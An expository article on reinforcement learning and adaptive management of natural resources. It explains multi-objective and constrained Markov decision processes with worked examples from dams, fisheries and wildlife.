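# Multiple Objectives and Delayed Feedback in Sequential Decisions: Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Management

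## The decision problem, reinforcement learning and adaptive management

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes repeated choices, and each choice changes the situation in which they make the next. Running a hydropower dam is a typical case. The operator decides how much water to release. Power customers want releases to follow demand, fish need flows steady and warm enough to spawn in, and boaters want water in the river on summer weekends. No schedule meets all these needs. The operator also learns the results slowly. A bad spring for spawning shows up in counts of adult fish only years later, and by then floods, droughts and many other releases have also affected those counts.

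Two fields have formalized such problems largely separately, though both use the same piece of mathematics. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies how a program can learn good decisions from rewards. Adaptive management, which took shape among fisheries and wildlife scientists in the 1970s, means managing a natural resource while learning from the results how it responds.

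### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. The *state* $s$ describes the situation at the moment of decision, such as the reservoir level, the season and the size of the fish stock. The *action* $a$ is what the decision maker does. A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ one step later, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the step a numerical score.

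The Markov property requires the state to contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on what counts as a state, and it makes a practical difference for slow-growing animals. For fish, the state must include the young of the last few springs as well as today's count of adults, because those young are already in the river and will soon join the adults whatever the operator does now.

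A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, each one discounted for its distance:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 100 that arrives four years late counts for about 81 if $\gamma$ is 0.95 a year, and about 41 if it is 0.8.

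The value of a policy in a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the return one can expect from following the policy from there. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), most standard solution methods rest on the Bellman equation, which ties this value to the values of the states that may come next. Write $\bar{R}(s,a)$ for the reward to expect from action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the possible next states. For a policy that picks a single action $\pi(s)$ in each state, the equation is:

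$$V^{\pi}(s) = \bar{R}(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

In words: the value of a state is the reward expected from the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. The best possible policy picks, in every state, the action that makes the right-hand side largest:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ \bar{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{*}(s') \Big\}$$

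The equation reduces a problem about the whole future to a problem about one step, provided the values of the next states are correct. Dynamic programming, the classical way of solving an MDP, computes these values by working backwards from a distant end point or by repeating the calculation until they stop changing.

A small invented example illustrates the equation. A river is either healthy or depleted, and a single number scores each year's power and fishing together. Pulsed releases that follow electricity demand score 10 on a healthy river and 5 on a depleted one; steady releases score 8 and 3. Pulsing depletes a healthy river with probability one half and never lets a depleted one recover. Steady releases keep a healthy river healthy and restore a depleted one with probability one half. Pulsing scores 2 more than steady releases in either state. Yet with $\gamma = 0.9$, a healthy river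 is worth 80 under steady releases and only about 59 under permanent pulsing. Reducing the weight on the future to $\gamma = 0.5$, with everything else unchanged, reverses the order, with values of 16 for steady releases and about 16.7 for pulsing.

### More than one reward

The scores of 10 and 8 depend on a judgement about the relative value of electricity and fish, which somebody had to make to combine them into one number. Most reinforcement learning researchers accept this step, usually starting from the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Roijers and colleagues reply that somebody must then state the rule for converting the objectives into that signal, and that a divided committee or legislature may be unable to do so.

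Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe how engineers handle multiple objectives for a reservoir. The engineers assign a large penalty to floods, a positive reward to power and a negative reward to unmet irrigation demand, then run the learner and adjust the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. One of the paper's objections is that the engineer ends up guessing at preferences that belong to a government or to the people around the lake.

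Wildlife statisticians make the same distinction. In *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty*, Gimenez, Keller and Milleret (2026) say that scientists supply knowledge of how the system works, while decision makers supply the objectives and the trade-offs. In their example of wolf culling in France, scientists can use population estimates to calculate the probability that the population will fall below a critical threshold next year, but population data cannot determine how much weight that risk deserves against the benefits of removing wolves, such as fewer attacks on livestock.

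The alternative is to keep the objectives separate. In a multi-objective MDP, the reward is a vector with one number per objective, so the value of a policy is also a vector. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation still holds for each objective separately. But finding the best policy requires taking a maximum, and vectors can't always be ranked. For example, a policy worth 50 in power and 20 in fish is better for power but worse for fish than one worth 40 and 30.

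What survives is a partial ordering, *Pareto dominance*. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i \text{ and } V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for some } i$$

As long as everyone agrees that more of each objective is better, a manager can throw out dominated policies without asking anybody how much they care about fish. Choosing among the rest takes more information. Consider a fishery whose catch is also food for birds, and three harvest policies with these long-run values:

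| Harvest policy | Fishing income | Bird abundance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

None of the three dominates another.

### Adaptive management

So far we have assumed that the transition function $T$ is known. Nobody knows it for a real river or fish stock, and adaptive management began as a response to this. Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, a guide for the US Department of the Interior, trace the idea to the fisheries scientists Beverton and Holt, who observed in 1957 that regulations change a fishery and so produce the information that regulators lack.

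The name "adaptive management" came two decades later, from the ecologist C. S. Holling and from Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn. Holling led a group at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, and his *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) set out the group's approach. IIASA's summary for officials, *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), describes a series of workshops with research periods between them. Managers, scientists and advocates of conflicting interests build a computer model together and use it to test options. After choosing an option, they continue to monitor and adjust.

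Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, extended the idea towards treating management as an experiment. His opening case is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Records from 1939 to 1973 relate the number of fish allowed to spawn to the number of offspring that reached the fishery four years later. Over the range that managers had tried, more spawners meant proportionally more fish. The records do not extend beyond that range. They fit both a curve that bends down once the spawning grounds get crowded and one that levels off at a higher yield, and the two curves imply different harvest rules.

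The obvious test is to let more fish spawn. Some biologists objected that fishermen would lose catch now, and perhaps their trust in the managers, and that basic research could settle the question without disturbing the fishery. Walters took the first objection seriously. He rejected the second because some of the limiting factors, such as disease among crowded spawners, appear only when the whole population grows, so small local studies would miss them. An earlier calculation on the same salmon by Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, had already supported an experimental increase in spawners. That result depends on the candidate curves they used, but it shows that one can weigh the losses from an experiment against its likely benefit before running it.

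Later writers turned this into a standard procedure. Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, divides it into two phases. In the set-up phase, managers and stakeholders agree on objectives, a list of possible actions, a set of models that embody rival hypotheses about the resource, and a monitoring plan. Then a cycle begins:

1. Managers choose an action in the light of the objectives, the current state of the resource and their current confidence in each model.
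2. They monitor what happens.
3. They compare each model's prediction with the monitoring data, and shift confidence towards the models that predicted well.
4. They choose again.

Step 3 can be done exactly with Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of each model. If two models start out equally probable and the observed count was three times as probable under the first, the first now has a probability of 0.75. These probabilities make up the manager's *belief*. Managers also write down their predictions in advance, which distinguishes the method from plain trial and error, where a failed policy gives little guidance on what to try next.

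Williams lists four sources of uncertainty: random variation in the environment, regulations that only loosely control what people do, imperfect monitoring, and ignorance of how the system works. The cycle is mainly meant to reduce the last of these. Imperfect monitoring makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker sees the true state only through noisy observations.

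Objectives can also change. Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, add a slower loop in which managers reconsider how the problem is set up. In Florida, alligator managers first aimed to avoid a population decline. The population then grew, as did complaints about nuisance alligators, and the objective became to keep numbers within 25% of their 1980s levels.

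### Learning a policy from experience

A reinforcement learning program, or *agent*, also starts without knowing $T$. It acts, observes the next state and the reward, and adjusts. One widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

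The bracket is the gap between what the agent experienced and what it expected, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. The update is the Bellman optimality equation without $T$. It uses the single observed next state in place of the sum over all possible ones, and averages over many repetitions. Methods that work without $T$ are called *model-free*. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, so states can be as complex as a video image.

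Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, set the two fields side by side. The state is what monitoring measures, the action is a harvest quota or a flow regime, the reward expresses the management objectives, and in both fields the task is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of future rewards. The match goes down to the equations. In *Value of sample information in dynamic, structurally uncertain resource systems*, the value of a management strategy $A_t$ is

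$$V(A_t \mid x_t, q_t) = R(a_t, x_t) + \sum_{x_{t+1}} \bar{P}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t, q_t)\, V(A_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1}, q_{t+1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the resource, $q_t$ is the belief over the competing models, and $\bar{P}$ is the average of their predictions, weighted by that belief. This is again the Bellman equation, but without discounting and with the manager's belief included in the state.

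An adaptive manager learns how the river works and derives a policy from that, whereas a model-free agent learns what to do directly and may never be able to predict next year's fish count. Chapman and colleagues see several weaknesses in adaptive management. Someone has to list the candidate models, there has to be enough evidence in the data to distinguish between them, and the rules of the system have to stay the same, which a changing climate makes doubtful.

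Computation is a further limit. Walters and Hilborn calculated that a salmon model with six state variables at ten levels each, ten catch levels and ten random outcomes needs about $10^8$ evaluations for every time step. Computers are far faster than they were in 1975, but each additional ten-level variable still multiplies the count by ten. Modellers therefore simplify heavily. For example, the formal model for a dam on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama had three system states and four flow options.

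Chapman and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning could relax these limits by learning from simulated, historical or real experience. They cite an agent that learned 49 Atari video games with one network design, and another that steered a stratospheric balloon over the Pacific for 39 days. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to managing a river, mainly because experience is scarce there. An agent may train over hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes, whereas a programme with annual monitoring gets one new observation a year. Historical records help a little, but they contain only the outcomes of actions that people took.

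Nearly all the agent's experience has to come from a simulator, which is itself a model of the ecosystem that somebody wrote. "Model-free" therefore describes only the learning algorithm. The approach still has advantages, because the simulator can be far too complicated for dynamic programming and the agent can train on many different versions of it. But a wrong assumption about salmon does as much harm in a simulator as in a list of candidate models, and it may be harder to find. Chapman and colleagues themselves warn that agents trained in one environment often fail after small changes because they have fitted details as trivial as the units of measurement.

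A manager with explicit models can see which hypothesis became less credible this year and tell stakeholders why the quota changed. A trained network doesn't provide that explanation, and Chapman and colleagues ask who would be accountable for a bad outcome. Neither method determines whose objectives go into the reward. Their paper is a review, and it makes a better case for the correspondence between the fields than for the hope that reinforcement learning would outperform existing programmes.

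### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on how well these methods work. Theorems establish what follows if a model's assumptions hold, but not whether a given river satisfies them. Simulation experiments can compare many policies fairly over thousands of simulated years, though the results depend on the rules the experimenters chose for the simulation. Records of running programmes show what agencies decided and how fish or duck populations changed afterwards, but seldom what would have happened under a different policy. Surveys measure how often managers complete the adaptive management cycle, without measuring whether the resource improved as a result.

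## Theory of combining objectives through weights, utility functions and sets of policies

The simplest way to combine objectives is to give each one a fixed weight and add them up. With a weight of $w$ on fishing income and $1-w$ on bird abundance, a harvest policy scores

$$V_w^{\pi} = w\,V_{\text{income}}^{\pi} + (1-w)\,V_{\text{birds}}^{\pi}$$

Linear scalarisation combines objectives into a weighted sum, and its appeal is mostly practical. The weighted sum of two long-run totals equals the long-run total of the weighted yearly rewards, so an analyst can apply the weights to each year's reward vector and solve the result as an ordinary MDP, using the standard Bellman equation.

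### The policy that no weight selects

Of the three harvest policies, A yields 10 in income and no birds, B yields 4.5 of each, and C yields no income and 10 in birds. With weight $w$ on income and $1-w$ on birds, A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$, and B scores 4.5 at every weight. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, so A or C always scores at least 5 and beats B. Yet a town that wants some fishing and some birds might well prefer B.

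On a graph with income on one axis and birds on the other, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5, 5). A weighted sum can only select policies on the convex hull, the outer edge of the cloud of points. Here the hull includes A and C but not B, although all three are on the Pareto front. If B yielded 5.5 of each, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

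Adjusting the weights by trial and error doesn't help. The best policy is A at $w = 0.51$ and C at $w = 0.49$, so an engineer who gradually raised the weight on birds to find a compromise would see no change until the policy switched to closing the fishery. Hayes and colleagues give a milder warning that doubling the reward for power output doesn't double the power.

Conservation planners have the same problem. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (Dujardin and Chadès, 2016) discusses a model of two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. Each year for 20 years, managers introduce otters, control them, enforce the ban on abalone poaching, or split their effort between control and enforcement. Earlier analysts had weighted the two species and tried several values for the weights. Dujardin and Chadès object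 that weighted sums favour extreme solutions and tend to miss balanced ones.

They also object that the weights are hard to interpret. A weight on a physical quantity is a price. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the market prices per kilo. Birds have no market price, and Dujardin and Chadès note that economists' estimates of the value of a species can differ tenfold depending on the method.

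Without prices, even "equal weights" has no fixed meaning. Suppose the table counts birds in thousands and someone changes the unit to hundreds. C now scores 100 on birds, and equal weights favour it over A by ten to one, although the number of birds is the same. The convex hull stays the same, because a smaller weight on birds can offset the larger numbers, but a given weight now selects a different policy.

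Analysts often respond by dividing each objective by the range between its lowest and highest achievable values. This removes the units but makes the weights depend on the range. If someone discovers a policy that supports 20 units of birds and this doubles the range, each unit counts for half as much as before, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Dujardin and Chadès prefer to ask managers for a target level on each objective, which they call a reference point. An algorithm then finds the policy whose largest scaled shortfall from these targets is smallest. With targets of 5 and 5, B misses each by 0.5, while A and C each miss one by 5, so the algorithm chooses B. Managers who dislike the result change the targets and rerun the calculation.

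### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument in favour of weighted sums comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It concerns people's utilities rather than physical quantities. Suppose that each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the group as a whole does so too. Suppose also that whenever every member is indifferent between two prospects, the group is indifferent as well. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

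$$W = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

If the group also sides with any member who has a preference when nobody else objects, all the weights $a_i$ are positive.

Because of the indifference condition, the group's ranking can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin between two prospects gives each member the average of their expected utilities for the two, and it must also give the group the average of its own. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant has this property for every possible mixture of prospects.

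Harsanyi's theorem does not support adding up dollars and birds with fixed weights, though people sometimes cite it for that. Suppose a fisher's utility is the square root of fishing income and a birdwatcher's is the square root of bird abundance, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. With equal weights of one half, A and C now score about 1.58 and B scores 2.12. B wins for every weight between roughly 0.33 and 0.67. The group's utility is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, as Harsanyi requires, and B scores highest on it, although B could not score highest on any weighted sum of income and bird abundance.

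The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, so choices alone can't show how a fisher's gain compares with a birdwatcher's loss, and somebody has to make that comparison on other grounds.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In adaptive management, stakeholders often disagree about them, for example when they believe different models of the same fish stock. The economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, Harsanyi's conditions can generally all hold only if the group follows a single member.

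The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection, about fairness, in 1967. If the group is indifferent between A and C, then under expected utility theory it must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin flip between the two. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives both sides a chance. Whether a coin flip can be better than both of its outcomes matters a great deal for algorithms.

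### Utility of the average and average utility

Divide the values in the table by 10, call them $x$ and $y$, and score each policy by

$$u(x,y) = x + y + xy$$

The product term rewards having some of both. A and C each score 1, and B scores $0.45 + 0.45 + 0.2025 = 1.1025$, so B beats both.

A fourth option is to flip a coin once, then follow A or C for good. On average it yields 0.5 of each objective, and $u(0.5, 0.5) = 1.25$, which is higher than B's utility. But each possible outcome has a utility of only 1, so the average utility is also 1, which is lower than B's. Whether the coin flip is better than B therefore depends on whether one averages before or after applying the utility function.

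The multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) literature has a name for each. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) is the utility of the average, and *expected scalarised returns* (ESR) is the average of the utilities:

$$\text{SER} = u\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big]\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big)\Big]$$

Expected scalarised returns (ESR) and scalarised expected returns (SER) are equal when the utility function is a weighted sum. For other utility functions, Hayes and colleagues advise choosing between them by whether people benefit from a single outcome or from the average over many. ESR suits a patient, who cares about the outcome of one course of treatment, while SER suits a commuter who makes the same trip every day and may care only about the average.

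A single large fishery looks more like the patient. If the coin comes up A, the birds are gone, and the average of the two outcomes never occurs. An agency that manages hundreds of small lakes could instead flip a coin for each lake, and the region would end up with about half of each benefit.

A manager can sometimes get the average without randomizing by alternating between actions over time. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a single state and three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the balanced action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). But the example has no dynamics. Alternating may not produce the average for a bird colony, because starving every second year may also harm the colony in the years between.

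### What this does to learning algorithms

Any nonlinear utility function is a problem for the Bellman equation, because the utility of the total reward no longer equals the sum of the yearly utilities. Under the rule above, a year worth (1, 0) and a year worth (0, 1) each score 1, for a sum of 2, but their total of (1, 1) scores 3.

A standard repair under ESR is to include the running totals in the state. Roijers and colleagues show why this information matters with a rule that counts only the smaller of two totals. An agent must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which brings the smaller total to 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings the smaller total to 5 instead of 4. Once the state includes the totals, ordinary methods apply again, although the number of states can grow enormously.

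SER causes a deeper problem for Q-learning, which picks an action by comparing what can still happen from the current state. The utility of an average return also depends on what happens in all the cases where chance led to a different state.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tested how much this matters on a very small problem called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can take one of three routes:

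| Route | Success, outward | Mean time, outward | Success, return | Mean time, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The goal is to minimise the average time while completing at least 88% of trips. The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which completes 90% of trips and takes an average time of 14.5.

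A Q-learning agent on planet B, however, plans to return directly, because from there the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold, and is faster than the indirect one. Given that plan, only the indirect route out from planet A keeps the overall success rate above 88%. The agent therefore flies out indirectly and returns directly, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9. To do better, the agent on planet B would have to take into account the outbound trips that fail before reaching it.

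Ding and colleagues trained the baseline algorithm 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each. It found the best policy in one run and the indirect-then-direct policy in 13. Part of the variation came from noise in the estimates, because with a hard threshold, a small error can make an unacceptable policy look acceptable. When they gradually reduced the learning rate to zero during training, the noise subsided and all 20 runs produced the same wrong policy.

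They then tried three fixes, all with the shrinking learning rate. One added a penalty to the success objective whenever the ship was lost. Another gave the agent running statistics about all episodes, including those that never reached the current state. The last made the agent commit to a complete policy before each trip. The table shows how many of 20 runs found the best policy on the original task and on two variants.

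| Method | Original task | Extra stop on the way out | Time costs rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Penalty for losing the ship | 20 | 0 | not reported |
| Statistics about all episodes | 20 | not reported | 0 |
| Commitment to a whole policy | 20 | 20 | 19 |

Committing to a whole policy was the only approach that worked in every case, but it doesn't scale. With three actions per state, two states allow nine policies and ten states allow 59,049.

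This is a toy problem, and Ding and colleagues chose a threshold rule partly because they knew it was sensitive to noise. But environmental targets often have the same form, such as a limit on the probability that a stock collapses. An agency that trained a Q-learning agent on such a target could get a stable, plausible but inferior policy and see no sign that anything was wrong. Reservoir planners often evaluate complete policies in a simulator, which avoids this failure.

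### Fairness and strict priorities

Some utility functions have a specific moral purpose. The max-min rule scores a policy only by its worst-off objective, so A and C score 0 and B scores 4.5. A tiny gain in birds would therefore outweigh a huge gain in income if birds were worse off.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use a less drastic rule, the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the values from worst to best and gives the largest weight to the worst:

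$$\text{GGF}_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_D > 0$$

Here $v_1^{\uparrow}$ is the smallest value, $v_2^{\uparrow}$ the next smallest, and so on. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A and C score 4 and B scores 4.5. B scores higher than both when the weight on the lower-valued objective exceeds 0.55. The rule approaches max-min as that weight approaches 1, and a plain average as the weights become equal.

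The rule has three properties that Siddique and colleagues require of a fair solution. It never selects a dominated policy, it treats all the objectives alike, and it favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off. Treating the objectives alike makes sense when each one is the welfare of a person or a village, but less sense for income and birds, which are measured in different units and need a common scale before they can be sorted from worst to best.

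Because Siddique and colleagues apply the rule to expected values, randomising can be fairer than any fixed choice, as with the coin flip between A and C, which scores 5. The rule also makes plans unstable over time, which is another way in which the Bellman equation fails. A plan that favours fishers for ten years and birds afterwards may be fair when judged from the start. But a new manager who applies the same rule in year ten to the remaining years would find the plan unfair to fishers and want to change it.

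They prove that this instability disappears for long-run average rewards if the system can get from any state to any other, excluding states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. A fish stock that good management preserves and bad management wipes out doesn't meet this condition, because it can't recover from extinction.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) extends the approach to sets of fair policies. One of its theoretical results is that for Gini-type rules the fair policies remain within the set that weighted sums can find. This can't be true of every set of fixed policies, because a Gini rule choosing among A, B and C can select B, which is off the hull. If policies can be mixed, a coin flip between A and C does better than B and uses only policies on the hull.

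Lexicographic rules set strict priorities. A manager who puts birds first compares policies on birds alone and uses income only to break ties. This rule selects C, and under it no amount of income could compensate for the loss of one bird. Adding a threshold makes the rule more practical. A manager who chooses the highest-income policy among those with at least 4 units of birds selects B. The rule in Space Traders also uses a threshold in this way.

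### Choosing from a set of policies

All these rules require someone to state a utility function in advance. The alternative is to compute a set of good policies first and let people choose afterwards.

Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for computing a set of policies. In the first, the weights become known only after planning. A transport authority may need to trade off travel time against pollution credits whose price changes every day, and replanning the whole network each morning would take too long. It can instead compute the best policy for every possible price in advance and look up the right one when the price is known. In the second, nobody can state the weights, as when a committee is divided. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to choose among actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, and that decision analysts have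 long worked this way.

In their reservoir example, Hayes and colleagues would have the algorithm produce the set of policies and a local council or government choose from it. Keeping the objectives separate also makes decisions easier to explain. In another of their examples, a household robot has broken a vase. If the robot used a single score, it could report only that avoiding the vase would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have raised the probability of hitting the dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then dispute either that estimate or the priority given to the dog.

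They also describe two engineering studies of wet clutch control. The first trained a controller with a single reward that combined speed and smoothness, and got acceptable results. The later study tried several utility functions and found some policies that were better than those in the first.

Which set to compute depends on what the people choosing might want. If the algorithm returns only the convex hull, B will never appear on the menu, and the council won't know that it existed. The results in the survey by Roijers and colleagues, extended to ESR, come down to this:

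| What people might care about | Is mixing acceptable? | What the set must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Some weighted sum | Either way | The convex hull |
| Any increasing utility of the average | Yes | The convex hull, plus mixtures of its members |
| Any increasing utility of the average | No | The Pareto front, including policies that change over time |
| The utility of each outcome | Either way | Policies compared by their full range of outcomes |

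The second row shows why computing the whole Pareto front is often unnecessary. Flipping a coin to choose between A and C gives an average of (5, 5), which dominates B. But mixing isn't always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be unethical, and a fishing community might feel the same about a coin flip that affects its livelihood.

Much of the recent theory concerns the last row. A policy that reliably yields 5 of each objective has the same average as the coin flip between A and C, so a menu that lists only averages cannot distinguish them. Under the rule $x + y + xy$, the reliable policy is worth 1.25 to someone who cares about outcomes and the coin flip is worth 1. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) develops solution sets for such people by comparing the whole distribution of results. The thesis also shows how to learn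 a Pareto front by breaking it into a series of single-objective problems, and proves that the procedure converges.

Sets of policies also have drawbacks. The number of Pareto-optimal policies can grow exponentially with the size of the MDP. Dujardin and Chadès think the front becomes difficult to compute, display and analyse with more than three objectives, so they prefer moving a target around. Roijers and colleagues mention thinning out the set by dropping policies that differ from others by less than some tolerance. A council that can't agree on weights may also fail to agree later on a policy from the set, although it will at least be arguing about real options.

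### Is a single reward enough?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning needs vector rewards. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward, a claim they distinguish from the older reward hypothesis. A squirrel, for example, needs perception, memory and planning to minimise its hunger. They write that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward would also cover the special cases.

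Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations miss policies like B, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. They also argued that vector rewards are more general, since a single reward is a vector of length one. An agent that observes each objective separately can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that sees only the combined score has to start learning again. They also gave an example from biology. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can wait hours or days to respond to hunger, and separate bodily systems handle the two.

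The argument about adaptation seems right, and it matters for any programme whose objectives may be revised. The argument about B is weaker than it looks because it rules out only weighted sums. One could still use the value of a nonlinear utility function as the single reward. The remaining question is which preferences a single reward can express.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer this exactly. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express such preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

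1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
4. *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
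5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms are the classical axioms of expected utility. With the fifth, the value of a history takes the familiar form $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where the discount factor may vary from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly shows that, without a further axiom of additivity, a sum of rewards may not be enough, and the agent also needs a signal that multiplies later rewards.

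The rules in this section differ in which axioms they satisfy. The rule $x + y + xy$, applied to averages (SER), violates independence, so no single reward can express this preference. A and C both score 1, so independence requires the coin flip between them to score 1 as well, but it scores 1.25. Diamond objected to the same axiom in his criticism of Harsanyi.

When applied to each outcome (ESR), the same rule satisfies the first four axioms and fails only the fifth. For example, histories worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1, but adding a year worth (1, 0) to the start of each changes their scores to 2 and 3. A single reward can still express this preference if the reward can depend on the whole history, or if the state includes the running totals. So in this case, Vamplew and colleagues' argument is about convenience rather than possibility.

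Lexicographic rules violate continuity. Suppose birds come first, X and Y support equally many birds, X brings more income, and Z supports slightly fewer birds. Then X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. But any mixture of X and Z ranks below Y, however small the chance of Z, because it supports fewer birds on average. Bowling and colleagues trace the theory of such preferences to Melvin Hausner, who dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) provides an axiomatic framework for MDPs with lexicographic preferences. Bowling and colleagues also show that hard limits on one objective can violate both independence and continuity.

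Someone who finds the axioms compelling could conclude that all these rules are irrational and that a single reward is enough for any sensible goal, but this argument works best for one person with settled preferences. A river council is more likely to violate the completeness axiom, because its members may have no common view on how many megawatt-hours a salmon run is worth. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this lack of a preference from indifference.

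## Theory of treating some objectives as constraints

A council that can't agree on how many megawatt-hours a salmon run is worth may still agree that the run must not fall below a certain size. A constrained MDP represents this kind of agreement. It maximises one expected return while the others must reach set levels. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

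$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}^{\pi} \ge b_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m$$

Here $r$ is the reward to maximise, each $c_i$ is the reward for another objective, and $b_i$ is the level that objective must reach. An upper limit, such as one on flood damage, takes the same form with the signs reversed.

### Why the best policy may be random

Suppose the fishery board requires a bird abundance of at least 4.5. This rules out policy A (income 10, bird abundance 0). Policy B (4.5 on both) earns more than policy C (income 0, bird abundance 10), so B is the best single policy.

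But the constraint applies only to expected values, so a lottery does better. Choosing A with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.45 gives an expected income of 5.5 and an expected bird abundance of exactly 4.5. The lottery raises expected income by using C's surplus of birds, beyond what the board asked for, to offset A's shortfall. With one constraint, the best policy needs to mix at most two fixed policies, and each further constraint adds at most one more.

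Space Traders, the delivery problem in which at least 88% of trips must succeed, works the same way. The best fixed policy took an average time of 14.5. A ship can complete exactly 88% of trips in an average time of 11.2 if it teleports out on 80% of trips, flies out indirectly on the rest and always returns indirectly. Mixing routes this way is acceptable for a company that makes thousands of trips.

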